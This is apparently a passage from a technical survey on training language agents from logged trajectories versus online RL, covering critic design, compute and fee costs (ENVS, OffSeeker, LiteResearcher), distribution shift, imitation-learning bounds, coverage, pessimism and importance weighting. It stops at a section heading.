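Choosing among proposals helps QLASS but harms Q-Evolve, probably because their training data differ. QLASS trains its critic on trees that contain several actions from the same state, so the critic learns to make the kind of comparison it needs at inference. Q-Evolve's critic learns from separate attempts, usually with one action per state, and most proposals at inference are new to it. Picking the highest score then favours overestimated actions, just as the maximum in the Bellman update does.

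### A critic or a plain average?

A plain average of fairly sampled outcomes is unbiased, but it is noisy when a node has few attempts below it. A critic reduces the noise by pooling similar states, but its prediction errors bias the estimates, and the Bellman update spreads that bias to earlier steps.

QLASS sets a parent's value from its best recorded child, which adds another bias. Suppose two actions each lead to success half the time, and the tree contains one attempt at each. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, so the parent's expected value is 0.75 before discounting, although either action is worth only 0.5. Even so, Lin and colleagues got a better agent on their text simulations with best-child values than with averages, when they trained critics on each kind of label from the same trees and used them to select data for further SFT.

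Averaging the results of extra continuations needs no second model, but each continuation uses the environment. Zhang and colleagues count 600,000 environment steps for QLASS on ALFWorld, compared with about 20,000 for Q-Evolve. A critic has to be trained and then has to score every proposal, which can take little compute if the critic is a small addition to the agent, as in GLIDER.

A critic gives an estimate even in states the tree never reached, where a plain average has none, but that estimate may be wrong. On new tasks, Zhai and colleagues' critic picked the better of two actions 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% of the time on HotPotQA, compared with 50% for guessing.

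## How much does collecting trajectories once save?

The savings from collecting trajectories once, instead of running the environment for every update, depend on which of four quantities the developer measures. Environment interactions are the agent's actions, such as clicks in a shop or queries to a search engine. Fees are payments to outside services, such as search providers. GPU time is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours the developer reserves them, including idle hours. Elapsed time is how long the developer waits for the finished agent.

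Shortening rollouts can increase the total GPU time they use. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, using 8 GPUs for weight updates and 16 to 32 for rollouts. Doubling the rollout GPUs shortened the rollouts by only 19%, so their total GPU time rose by about 62%. Extra GPUs help less and less because each one handles fewer attempts at once, and because an agent can't begin a step before the previous one has finished. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited rollout GPUs, a batch of rollouts would take 216 seconds and the update 164 seconds, so the update GPUs would still be idle for about a quarter of the time.

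### Why online training pays again for every update

*ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a desktop agent online for 15 passes over 128 tasks, with eight rollouts per task in each pass. That makes 15,360 rollouts, which ran on 256 virtual machines in parallel. GRPO normally uses each rollout for one round of updates, after which the rollout is out of date. ARPO stores old successful rollouts, but it uses one only when all eight new rollouts for a task fail.

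Such failures are common on hard tasks. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal from the task, although the developer has run eight full attempts.

A developer could make several updates from each batch of trajectories, so that each update needs fewer new ones. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LiteResearcher* with a 4-billion-parameter research agent. With reused batches, the reward rose faster at first but later declined. The agent scored 66.8% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, compared with 68.9% when each batch was used for only one update.

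The cost of a rollout depends on the environment. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) builds synthetic copies of phone and computer applications. It estimates that a single pass through 1,000 environments, which takes 12,000 rollouts, would add over $28,000 in device rental and fees for a model that judges the results if run in real applications. An action takes 4.81 seconds in a real application and 0.42 seconds in a synthetic one, but a whole rollout is only about twice as fast in the synthetic version because the model still needs time to write its actions.

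*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for training an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench with 32 GPUs. An iteration took 366 seconds on average, of which 54% was spent generating text, 23% updating the weights, and 15% starting the environments. Iterations in which environments failed took 513 seconds, and about one in ten iterations in production had such failures.

Offline training keeps only the update, about 84 of the 366 seconds, which would make each iteration roughly four times as fast. *WM-R1* (2026) reports a similar ratio for phone agents, with 7.8 GPU-hours for a method that applies GRPO to stored trajectories and about 36.5 for an online method on the same hardware. The ratio can be larger. In Chen and Yuille's experiments, a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step. None of these ratios includes the time spent collecting the trajectories.

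### ENVS: search first, train afterwards

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does count trajectory collection, and it compares offline training with an online baseline, ARPO, from the same starting model. That model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses real desktop applications inside a virtual machine and a script checks the result.

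ENVS collects its log with a tree search. At each step, the starting model proposes 32 actions. A program reduces each one to a rough description, such as a click in a certain area of the screen or typed text, and groups the proposals that match. If they all match, the attempt continues. Otherwise, the search keeps up to three of the largest groups. The most common action runs on the current virtual machine. Each alternative gets a new machine, which replays the earlier actions before trying it. Branching therefore avoids generating the earlier actions again, but not executing them. ENVS limits the number of branches per step and per task to keep the search manageable.

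The grouping is imprecise, since two nearby clicks may hit different buttons. It also favours what the model already tends to do. If the right action is only the fourth most popular proposal, the search never tries it.

OSWorld's script then checks every finished branch, and ENVS discards the failures. The remaining log is unbalanced, because easy tasks produce more successes and long attempts contain more steps. To correct this, ENVS gives each step of task $i$ the weight

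$$w_i = \min\left(\frac{(1-\text{SR}_i)^{\beta}}{T_i},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

where $\text{SR}_i$ is the task's success rate during the search, $T_i$ is the number of steps the log holds for it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours hard tasks. The cap $w_{\max}$ stops a few lucky successes from dominating.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and no weight reaches the cap. An easy task with a success rate of 0.9 has 200 steps in the log, and a hard task with a success rate of 0.1 has 20. If every step had the same weight, the easy task would count ten times as much as the hard one. The formula gives the easy task a total weight of 0.1 and the hard task 0.9, so the hard task counts nine times as much. ENVS can set this balance exactly because the whole log is available before training begins. SFT then makes one pass over the weighted log.

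The table below gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Training | Trained tasks (86) | Held-out tasks (214) | All tasks (300) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | |
| ARPO, online | 81.4% | 4.7% | 26.7% | 184 |
| ENVS, offline | 87.2% | 7.5% | 30.3% | 138 |

ENVS solved 91 tasks, ARPO 80 and the starting model 68. On the held-out tasks the counts were 16, 10 and 5, so even ENVS failed more than nine in ten of the tasks it had not trained on. Much of the difference between the two groups arises because the trained tasks are ones the starting model sometimes solved, so the held-out group is mostly tasks it could not solve. ENVS could hardly have trained on those, because its log contains only the starting model's successes.

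Counting the best of eight attempts also favours an agent that varies its behaviour, because eight varied attempts are more likely to include a success than eight similar ones. In a test on 54 screens, the entropy of the agent's actions (a measure of how widely it spreads its choices) was 1.28 bits for the starting model, 1.64 after ENVS and 0.89 after ARPO. ENVS's lead might therefore be smaller for a user who gives the agent only one attempt. The ENVS team caution that they did not repeat every training run with different random seeds or try every form of online RL.

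With 30% of the log, ENVS solved 27.0% of the tasks, about the same as ARPO, and with 75% it solved 30.7%, slightly more than with the full log. If the GPU time for collection and training is proportional to the amount of data, a developer could have matched ARPO with about 41 GPU-hours.

A second experiment added pop-ups and other interruptions to the desktop during both training and testing. ENVS solved 29.0% of the tasks using 153 GPU-hours, and ARPO solved 21.7% using 192, but both solved 5.1% of held-out tasks. The agent's score on the refusal part of a related benchmark fell from 14.8% to 1.9% after training on the clean log, but was 16.7% after training on the log with interruptions.

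### When several training runs share a log

Let $C$ be the cost of collecting a log, $T$ the cost of one offline training run on it, and $R$ the cost of one online run, which includes its own rollouts. For $n$ training runs, offline training costs less when

$$C + nT < nR \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{C}{R-T}$$

provided that $R$ is larger than $T$. ENVS spent 31 of its 138 GPU-hours on training, which leaves 107 for collection. With $R = 184$, the threshold is

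$$\frac{107}{184-31} \approx 0.70$$

so the log pays for itself in the first run. One run costs 138 GPU-hours instead of 184, a saving of 25%. Five runs on the same log cost $107 + 5\times 31 = 262$ GPU-hours, while five online runs cost $5\times 184 = 920$, so the saving grows to 72%. It can never exceed 83%, because every offline run still costs 31 GPU-hours.

The larger saving is possible only when several runs can train on the same log. ENVS used one collection for all of its SFT variants on the clean desktop, including the tests with less data. Each variant of ARPO would have needed new rollouts, since a different training setting produces a different policy. But if the desktop software changes, the old screenshots may no longer match it, and the developer would then have to collect again. A developer who needs a new log for every run saves only 25%, however many runs they make. Comparing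 against five full online runs may also overstate the saving, because an online developer could test most settings in short runs and complete only one.

The threshold also depends on how efficient online training is. The system built by Gao and colleagues shortened training steps by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 compared with earlier systems. If improvements like this halved $R$ to 92 GPU-hours and left $C$ unchanged, the threshold would rise to 1.75, and the log would save compute overall only from the second run. Faster rollouts would probably reduce the compute needed for collection as well, though.

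### OffSeeker and its zero API cost

The same calculation works for fees, where $T$ is zero if training uses no outside service. Saving on fees is the main argument for OffSeeker, an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent that Zhou and colleagues (not the ENVS group) trained with only SFT and DPO. They argue that expensive online RL is "not all you need" for this kind of work.

The team first generated 66,000 questions. A language model listed random nouns, and a program searched the web for each one and collected rarely mentioned names from the pages it found. A search agent then traced the connections between these names, and another model turned the connections into questions and removed any clues that made the answer too easy to find. The proprietary models that produced the SFT data attempted such questions on the live web. The team kept 33,000 attempts that passed checks for tool errors,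 format, length, a correct answer and sound reasoning.

The table shows OffSeeker after each stage, next to WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that another team trained with online RL. BrowseComp tests agents on facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam tests them on expert-level academic questions. The last two benchmarks in the table test web research.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online RL |
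|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all six benchmark scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The finished agent scores higher than WebExplorer on three benchmarks and lower on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp.

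The team's pilot of online GRPO gives an idea of what OffSeeker avoided. Its 50 steps cost $350 in search fees. Each step used 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of 51,200 attempts at about seven searches each. The pilot ran on 64 GPUs for 17 to 25 hours, or between 1,070 and 1,600 GPU-hours.

The OffSeeker paper compares research agents and lists an API cost of $0 for OffSeeker and over $2,918 for WebExplorer. These figures cover only the search fees of an online RL stage, which OffSeeker doesn't have. They exclude the cost of collecting trajectories, even though the models that produced the SFT trajectories searched the live web.

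The team's assumptions of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches give an estimate of the missing amount. Searches for the 33,000 SFT trajectories cost about $495. The preference pairs add at least $315, because four attempts at a task yielded at most four pairs, so 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. The total is at least $810, or about $370 at the pilot's rate of seven searches per attempt. Both totals exclude rejected SFT attempts, searches made to write the questions, and fees for the proprietary models.

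By this count, OffSeeker's data required at least 54,000 attempts on the live web, slightly more than the online pilot. At seven searches per attempt, collecting the data costs more in search fees than one pilot, and it saves money only from the second run. But a full online run is much longer than the pilot's 50 steps. At 15 searches per task, collecting the data costs $810, clearly less than the estimate for WebExplorer at the same rate, so it saves money even if the developer trains only once.

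### Making the environment cheaper instead

A developer can also avoid search fees by keeping a copy of part of the web on their own machines. The agent still runs all its searches, but on the local copy. Qu and colleagues did this for LiteResearcher, which made 73.2 million tool calls during online training. Commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for those calls. Building the local copy, which holds about 32 million pages, cost $220 in search fees, not counting the machines that store and search it.

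The local copy also saves time. Opening a page takes 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9, and a search takes 0.15 seconds instead of about 1.5. The total waiting time for all the calls falls from about nine years to about four months, spread across hundreds of simultaneous requests.

The agent may lose a little accuracy because it never trains on the live web. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two otherwise identical agents, one trained with local search and the other with live search, for one epoch each. Training with local search was 13.1 times as fast, but the resulting agent scored 1.88 points lower on average.

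Local search reduces the cost of offline training too. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 97,000 research trajectories from a 120-billion-parameter model, which made 5.76 million searches. At commercial prices, the searches would have cost between $5,760 and $28,800, far more than the OffSeeker team's online pilot, but a local search engine avoided the fees. SFT then took about 8 hours on 8 GPUs, not counting the compute used to generate the trajectories.

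This saving depended on one round of live searching beforehand. Li and colleagues searched for pages containing evidence for the answers to 6,000 questions and added them to 15 million ordinary web pages. When they left these pages out and collected a smaller log, the trained agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, fell from 54.8% to 6.4%.

Failed attempts, which are usually discarded, used more than twice as many searches as successful ones. Training only on attempts with wrong answers gave 55.1%, practically the same as training only on correct ones. On this benchmark, the usual filter discarded the attempts that took the most searches to collect and did not improve the agent.

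### Is online RL unnecessary?

The ENVS result supports the OffSeeker team's claim, since an offline agent beat an online one that started from the same model, and used less GPU time. OpenResearcher, which used no reinforcement learning, also supports the claim. It scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 44.5% for Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of similar size whose training included an online stage. However, BrowseComp-Plus closely resembles OpenResearcher's training, since each uses a fixed set of documents and the same model for indexing them. Tongyi DeepResearch did better on the live web, scoring 43.4% on BrowseComp and 70.9% on GAIA, compared with 26.3% and 64.1% for OpenResearcher.

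The OffSeeker paper includes scores for the same agents before and after online RL. These show its effect better than comparisons between different teams' agents, which also differ in their base models and data. Online RL raised the scores of the SFT version of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points on four benchmarks, while DPO raised OffSeeker's scores on the same four by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Online RL doesn't always help, though. DeepDive-9B gained at most 3 points from it and lost 0.6 on the Chinese BrowseComp.

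Online RL after SFT improved LiteResearcher on all eight of its benchmarks. Its GAIA score rose from 55.6% to 71.3%, slightly above the 70.9% scored by the model that had supplied its SFT trajectories. Qu and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to their stable local environment. They point to another 4-billion-parameter agent that gained only 3.8 points on GAIA from online RL. It was trained on the live web, where unreliable services were a major source of noise in its rewards.

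A developer can therefore build a competitive agent without online RL, though online RL may still improve it. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a graphical-interface agent trained with SFT, then offline RL, then online RL. Its developers added the online stage because agents trained only offline often failed when they met a new layout or an unexpected screen partway through a task.

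## Why does an agent trained on a log fail in states the log lacks?

An agent trained on a log learns only from states that the behaviour policy reached. When it works on its own, its actions determine which states come next. One mistake can take it to a page that no recorded attempt contains, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

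Distribution shift can affect actions, states or both. In the earlier results-page example, the behaviour policy went to the next page only 10% of the time. If training makes the agent go there every time, its actions shift toward a choice that is rare in the log. Its states then shift too, because it always continues from page two, where the log has little data.

Let $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. Compared with the behaviour policy, $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ more often by the factor

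$$\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)} = \frac{d_t^{\pi}(s)}{d_t^{\pi_\beta}(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

The state ratio, on the left of the product, measures the shift in states, and the action ratio measures the shift in actions.

A developer can limit the shift in actions by penalising the agent for moving away from the behaviour policy. But the penalty gives no guidance in a state the log lacks, because the log has no actions there to stay close to. States can also shift when the agent's policy stays the same, for example if the shop redesigns its pages after the developer collects the log.

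### How small errors compound

If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its steps, and each step is independent of the others, the probability that it completes 50 steps without a mistake is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Real agents can do better than this if they can undo their mistakes, and worse if one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports results both better and worse than this simple model predicts.

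Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the compounding can get. Imagine an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still in the expert's states, but gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step $t$ spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

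With $\epsilon = 0.002$, the exact expected number of wrong steps is 2.5 in a 50-step task and 9.5 in a 100-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds in general. They also prove a much smaller bound for tasks that allow recovery. This bound depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An attempt by the expert can be changed into one by the imitator by handing over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the probability of a mistake at that step, so the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's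 by at most $uT\epsilon$.

In the shop, opening the wrong product might add two clicks, one to open it and one to go back. With $u = 2$, $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the expected number of extra clicks is at most two. But if the agent buys the wrong pillow, nobody can undo the purchase and the whole task fails.

The smaller bound applies only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the error rate $\epsilon$ also holds in the states the agent itself reaches, including those after a mistake. A developer who tests the agent on held-out parts of the log measures the error rate only in the behaviour policy's states, and may see 2% when the rate in the agent's own states is much higher.

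### Does a longer task always make imitation worse?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. But longer trajectories also contain more recorded actions to learn from, which can lower that rate. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe an earlier result by Foster and colleagues for training with the ordinary SFT loss. Suppose the expert's policy is one of the $|\Pi|$ policies that the model could represent, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. After training on $n$ expert trajectories, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

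$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

This bound does not depend directly on the number of steps, so a longer task does not worsen it as long as the model doesn't need to be more complex to represent what the expert does.

The guarantee fails if the model cannot represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance between a model and the expert by comparing the probabilities they assign to whole trajectories. They construct cases in which some available model is close to the expert, but SFT picks one whose squared distance is larger than that model's by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness in the worst case, even if it collects new data during training. Another method avoids this weakness but is impractical to compute.

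This exception matters for language agents because developers often train a small model to imitate a much larger one. A log of human shopping has a similar problem if the shopper used knowledge the log doesn't record, such as remembering that one brand's pillows run small.

### Evidence from software agents

Language agents drift away from the experts they imitate. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* measures this drift for two students trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two students and the expert each made 50 attempts at ten software bugs. An embedding model turned the history at each step into a vector, and the researchers measured the distance between the students' distributions of vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly over about the first 10 steps, rose sharply until step 30 and then rose more slowly. Some of this distance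 may be harmless, since two agents can word their reasoning differently and still do the same thing.

Training the student in its own states tests more directly whether the drift does harm. Ross and colleagues proposed dataset aggregation (DAgger), in which the student acts, the expert labels each state with the action it would have taken there, and the student trains on all the labels collected so far. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) adapted DAgger to software agents by letting a 30-billion-parameter teacher take some of the steps, fewer and fewer as training went on.

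They ran a 4-billion-parameter student on 100 tasks and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in the states the student reached. With SFT on the teacher's trajectories, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose again to about 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. DAgger also solved more of the 466 tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified:

| Student | No training | SFT | DAgger |
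|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

The advantage over SFT is about 20 tasks for the smaller student and 30 for the larger one. SFT still accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models, so the log is useful even though its missing states limit what the agent can learn. The pattern also appears outside software tasks. *LLM4Cov* (2026) credits Caccia and colleagues with identifying the same bias in 2024 as a central cause of failure in web agents trained on expert trajectories.

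An imitator can also fail because a task is too hard for it. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes two animal-tracking tasks on which an imitator scored 0% accuracy. The researchers collected 50 more attempts per task, mostly controlled by the model, and labelled them with correct actions. After training on these, the model still scored 0% and placed no markers in 60 test attempts. The researchers conclude that the tasks were too hard for the model, but with so few new attempts, distribution shift may still have contributed.

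### Coverage and pessimism

Whether a log contains enough data depends on which policy the developer hopes to learn from it. The coverage coefficient expresses this as one number, the largest ratio of the target policy's visits to the log's:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)}$$

Suppose the right pillow is on page two of the results. The target policy goes to page two, opens the pillow's listing and buys it, taking each action with probability 1. The behaviour policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

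| Target policy's action | State ratio | Action ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to page two | 1 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 10 |
| Open the right pillow | 10 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50 |
| Buy it | 50 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 100 |

The coverage coefficient is 100, so only about 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts follow the whole path. If the behaviour policy never opened the right pillow, the coefficient would be infinite.

The answer also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose another 18% of attempts reached the same pillow page through a different search. If the state is the current page, 20% of the logged attempts reach it, the last product falls to 10, and the coefficient falls to 50. If the state is the full history, the added attempts are in a different state and the coefficient stays at 100.

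A log can cover one policy well and another poorly, even when both learned from it. Chen and colleagues compared online and offline agents on simulated control tasks. In a maze task, the online agent's final path ran through cells with a median of 650 visits in the log. The medians for two offline agents trained on the same log were 54.5 and 37. The online agent had collected the log, so the data was concentrated around its own path.

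Pessimism is a way to choose a policy when the log covers some policies much better than others. Suppose the log has 100 attempts with one action, of which 60 succeeded, and only two with another, both of which succeeded. The success rates are 0.60 and 1.00, but two attempts are weak evidence. A standard 95% lower bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts $\sqrt{\log(20)/(2n)}$ from each rate, where $n$ is the number of attempts. This gives 0.48 for the first action and 0.13 for the second, so a pessimistic learner picks the first.

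The same idea applies to whole policies. Suppose the log gives an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ that is wrong by at most $b(\pi)$, with a larger $b$ for poorly covered policies. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest $\hat J - b$ and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi^*) - 2b(\pi^*)$$

The loss depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. Poor coverage of bad policies does no harm, even if there are thousands of them, because the learner never assigns a high value to something just because data is missing. Conservative Q-learning applies a form of pessimism to individual actions. But pessimism affects only which states the agent aims for, so it doesn't teach the agent what to do if it ends up in a different state by accident.

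### What one outcome per trajectory costs

Ren and Xie combine coverage and pessimism in an algorithm for logs that record only one score per trajectory. The algorithm estimates a reward for every step so that the rewards in each trajectory add up to roughly its recorded score. It then finds a critic that fits the log and these rewards but gives the current policy as low a value as possible, and makes the actions that this critic rates highly more likely. After many rounds, it returns one of the resulting policies at random.

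Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and $T$. Under their assumptions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap to the best policy is at most about

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

A developer therefore needs about $T^4 C(\pi^*)/g^2$ trajectories to reduce the gap to $g$. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the $T^4/g^2$ in general, even when every action has a deterministic result and the coverage coefficient is at most 2. When the log records a reward at every step, the lower bound is $T^3/g^2$. This difference of a factor of $T$ in the number of trajectories corresponds to a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ in the error bound.

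A total score mixes the effects of all the steps, so a score of 9 in a 15-step task doesn't show which steps earned it. The learner has to separate the effects of the steps by comparing many trajectories. If the developer wants a gap of 10% of the maximum score, then $g = 0.1T$, and doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of trajectories needed. With step rewards, the lower bound on that number only doubles. Ren and Xie find nearly the same rate when the log contains preferences between pairs of trajectories instead of scores.

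The situation can be far worse if a task succeeds only when every step does. Imagine a lock with 20 dials, each with two positions, and a log of random attempts that records only whether the lock opened. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million times, and each failure rules out just one combination. If the log recorded whether each dial was right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind, the gap in success probability that any offline learner must accept in the worst case is at least

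$$\frac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-T}\right)$$

Getting the gap below 1/8 takes more than $2^{T-2}$ trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. It takes this many even though the log has good coverage by the paper's definition. Each dial position appears in half of the attempts, so the coverage coefficient is only 2.

In the lock example, the learner starts with no information about which actions are right, whereas a pretrained model usually starts out favoring the right ones. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, 36% of its 50-step attempts succeed, so the log contains plenty of successful attempts to learn from. But at 80% per step, only about one attempt in 70,000 succeeds.

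Several other assumptions may not fit language agents:

- The theorems work best when attempts often return to the same states. A language agent's state is its full history, which almost never repeats. If each combination of dials so far is a separate state, the lock's coverage coefficient is $2^{20}$ instead of 2.
- The trajectories must be independent attempts by one fixed policy, and the scores must be correct on average. Real logs often mix several models, leave out failures, or rely on a verifier that makes systematic errors.
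- The algorithm's critic must be able to represent the result of every Bellman update it might need. Nobody can easily check this for a large neural network.
- The $T^4$ result allows every step to earn an unknown reward. In WebShop only the purchase earns anything, so there is no sum of step rewards to untangle, although the agent still has to learn which earlier clicks made the purchase possible.

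Ren and Xie note that there are weaker definitions of coverage, which distinguish between states only as far as the model can. These definitions are more realistic for language agents, because a network trained on thousands of product pages can often handle a new one.

### Why reweighting the log breaks down

Importance weighting is the textbook way to learn about a new policy from an old policy's data. It counts a trajectory more if the new policy is more likely to produce it:

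$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\beta}\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\right) R(\tau)\right]$$

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the learner needs only the two policies' probabilities for the recorded actions. The result is correct on average if the behaviour policy could have produced every trajectory that the new policy can produce.

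A trajectory's weight is the product of its per-action probability ratios, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is $1.2^{20} \approx 38$, but at 0.8 times as likely it is about 0.01. A few trajectories therefore dominate the average.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Over $T$ steps, the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is $1.04^T$. Dividing the number of logged attempts by $1.04^T$ gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many attempts by the new policy would be as informative.

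| Steps | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 456 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 141 |
| 100 | 83 million | 20 |

A language model chooses each action token by token, so a single action of 100 tokens can do as much damage as the case in the last row. Importance weighting also can't help with missing states, because it can only reweight trajectories that are in the log.

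### Can the weights be steadied?

Developers have several ways to keep the weights under control. For an attempt with 20 ratios of 1.2, they give very different results:

| Method | Weight of the attempt |
|---|---|
| Full importance weight | 38 |
| Cap on the whole weight, here set at 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.2 |
| Student's own starting probabilities in the denominator | 1 at the first update |

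A cap reduces the noise but biases the estimate. The capped attempt counts for only 13% of what it should, and it is the kind of attempt that the new policy would make more often. With rewards of 0 or 1, a cap can only lower the expected estimate, so any bias understates the new policy's success rate.

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of each token instead. With a limit of 0.2, a token in a successful attempt stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a failed attempt stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. This works well when the data is only a few updates old. In an old log, many tokens may be past these limits from the start, and the agent learns nothing from them. Ratios for single tokens also correct only for the shift in actions, not for how much more often the new policy would reach the state in which the token appears.

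Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends the geometric mean for agents with long trajectories and one final reward, because it keeps small differences between tokens from building up. The resulting weight doesn't grow with the length of the attempt, so it doesn't show how much more likely the whole attempt has become.

If the log comes from another company's model, the teacher and the student may also divide text into different tokens, which makes a ratio of their token probabilities meaningless. Verma runs the student once over the recorded text and uses its probabilities in the denominator in place of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher went to page two 90% of the time and the student would do so 10% of the time. The correct ratio is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, but this substitution gives $0.1/0.1 = 1$.

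The first update is therefore weighted imitation of the log. Later ratios measure only how far the student has moved since it computed those probabilities, so they are steady but contain no information about the teacher. Verma warns that the data is still off-policy because the teacher chose the trajectories, and advises using the method as a warm start before online training.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) addresses a different weakness of learning from old failures. Correct and incorrect solutions to a maths problem share many tokens, so making a failure less likely can also make the steps that a correct solution needs less likely. A simple remedy is to give a failure less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, but by then the shared tokens may already have lost too much probability.

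Their method uses a forecast of the model's future probabilities instead. It assumes that training will continue in the direction it has taken so far from the reference model:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{-\lambda}$$

Here $a$ is a single token and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead to look. Suppose there are two possible tokens and training has lowered the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast is

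$$\frac{0.4^3}{0.4^3+0.6^3} \approx 0.23$$

The training weight of a whole solution is the geometric mean of its tokens' forecast probabilities. A failed solution made of such tokens would get a weight of 0.23 instead of 0.40, so the method reduces its influence on training before the damage is done.

Oh and colleagues trained models on eight recorded solutions per problem. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.3% across seven maths benchmarks with current probabilities as weights, 47.9% with DPO and 51.8% with the forecast. Replacing current probabilities with the forecast added 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. It also kept the smallest model's accuracy from collapsing during long training.

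These were maths problems, with further tests on programming, and no environment responded to the model as it worked. The forecast might also help agents, because their successful and failed attempts also share steps, such as a good opening search. But it changes only how strongly the agent learns from each recorded attempt, so it adds no information about pages missing from the log.

### What a tree can and cannot cover

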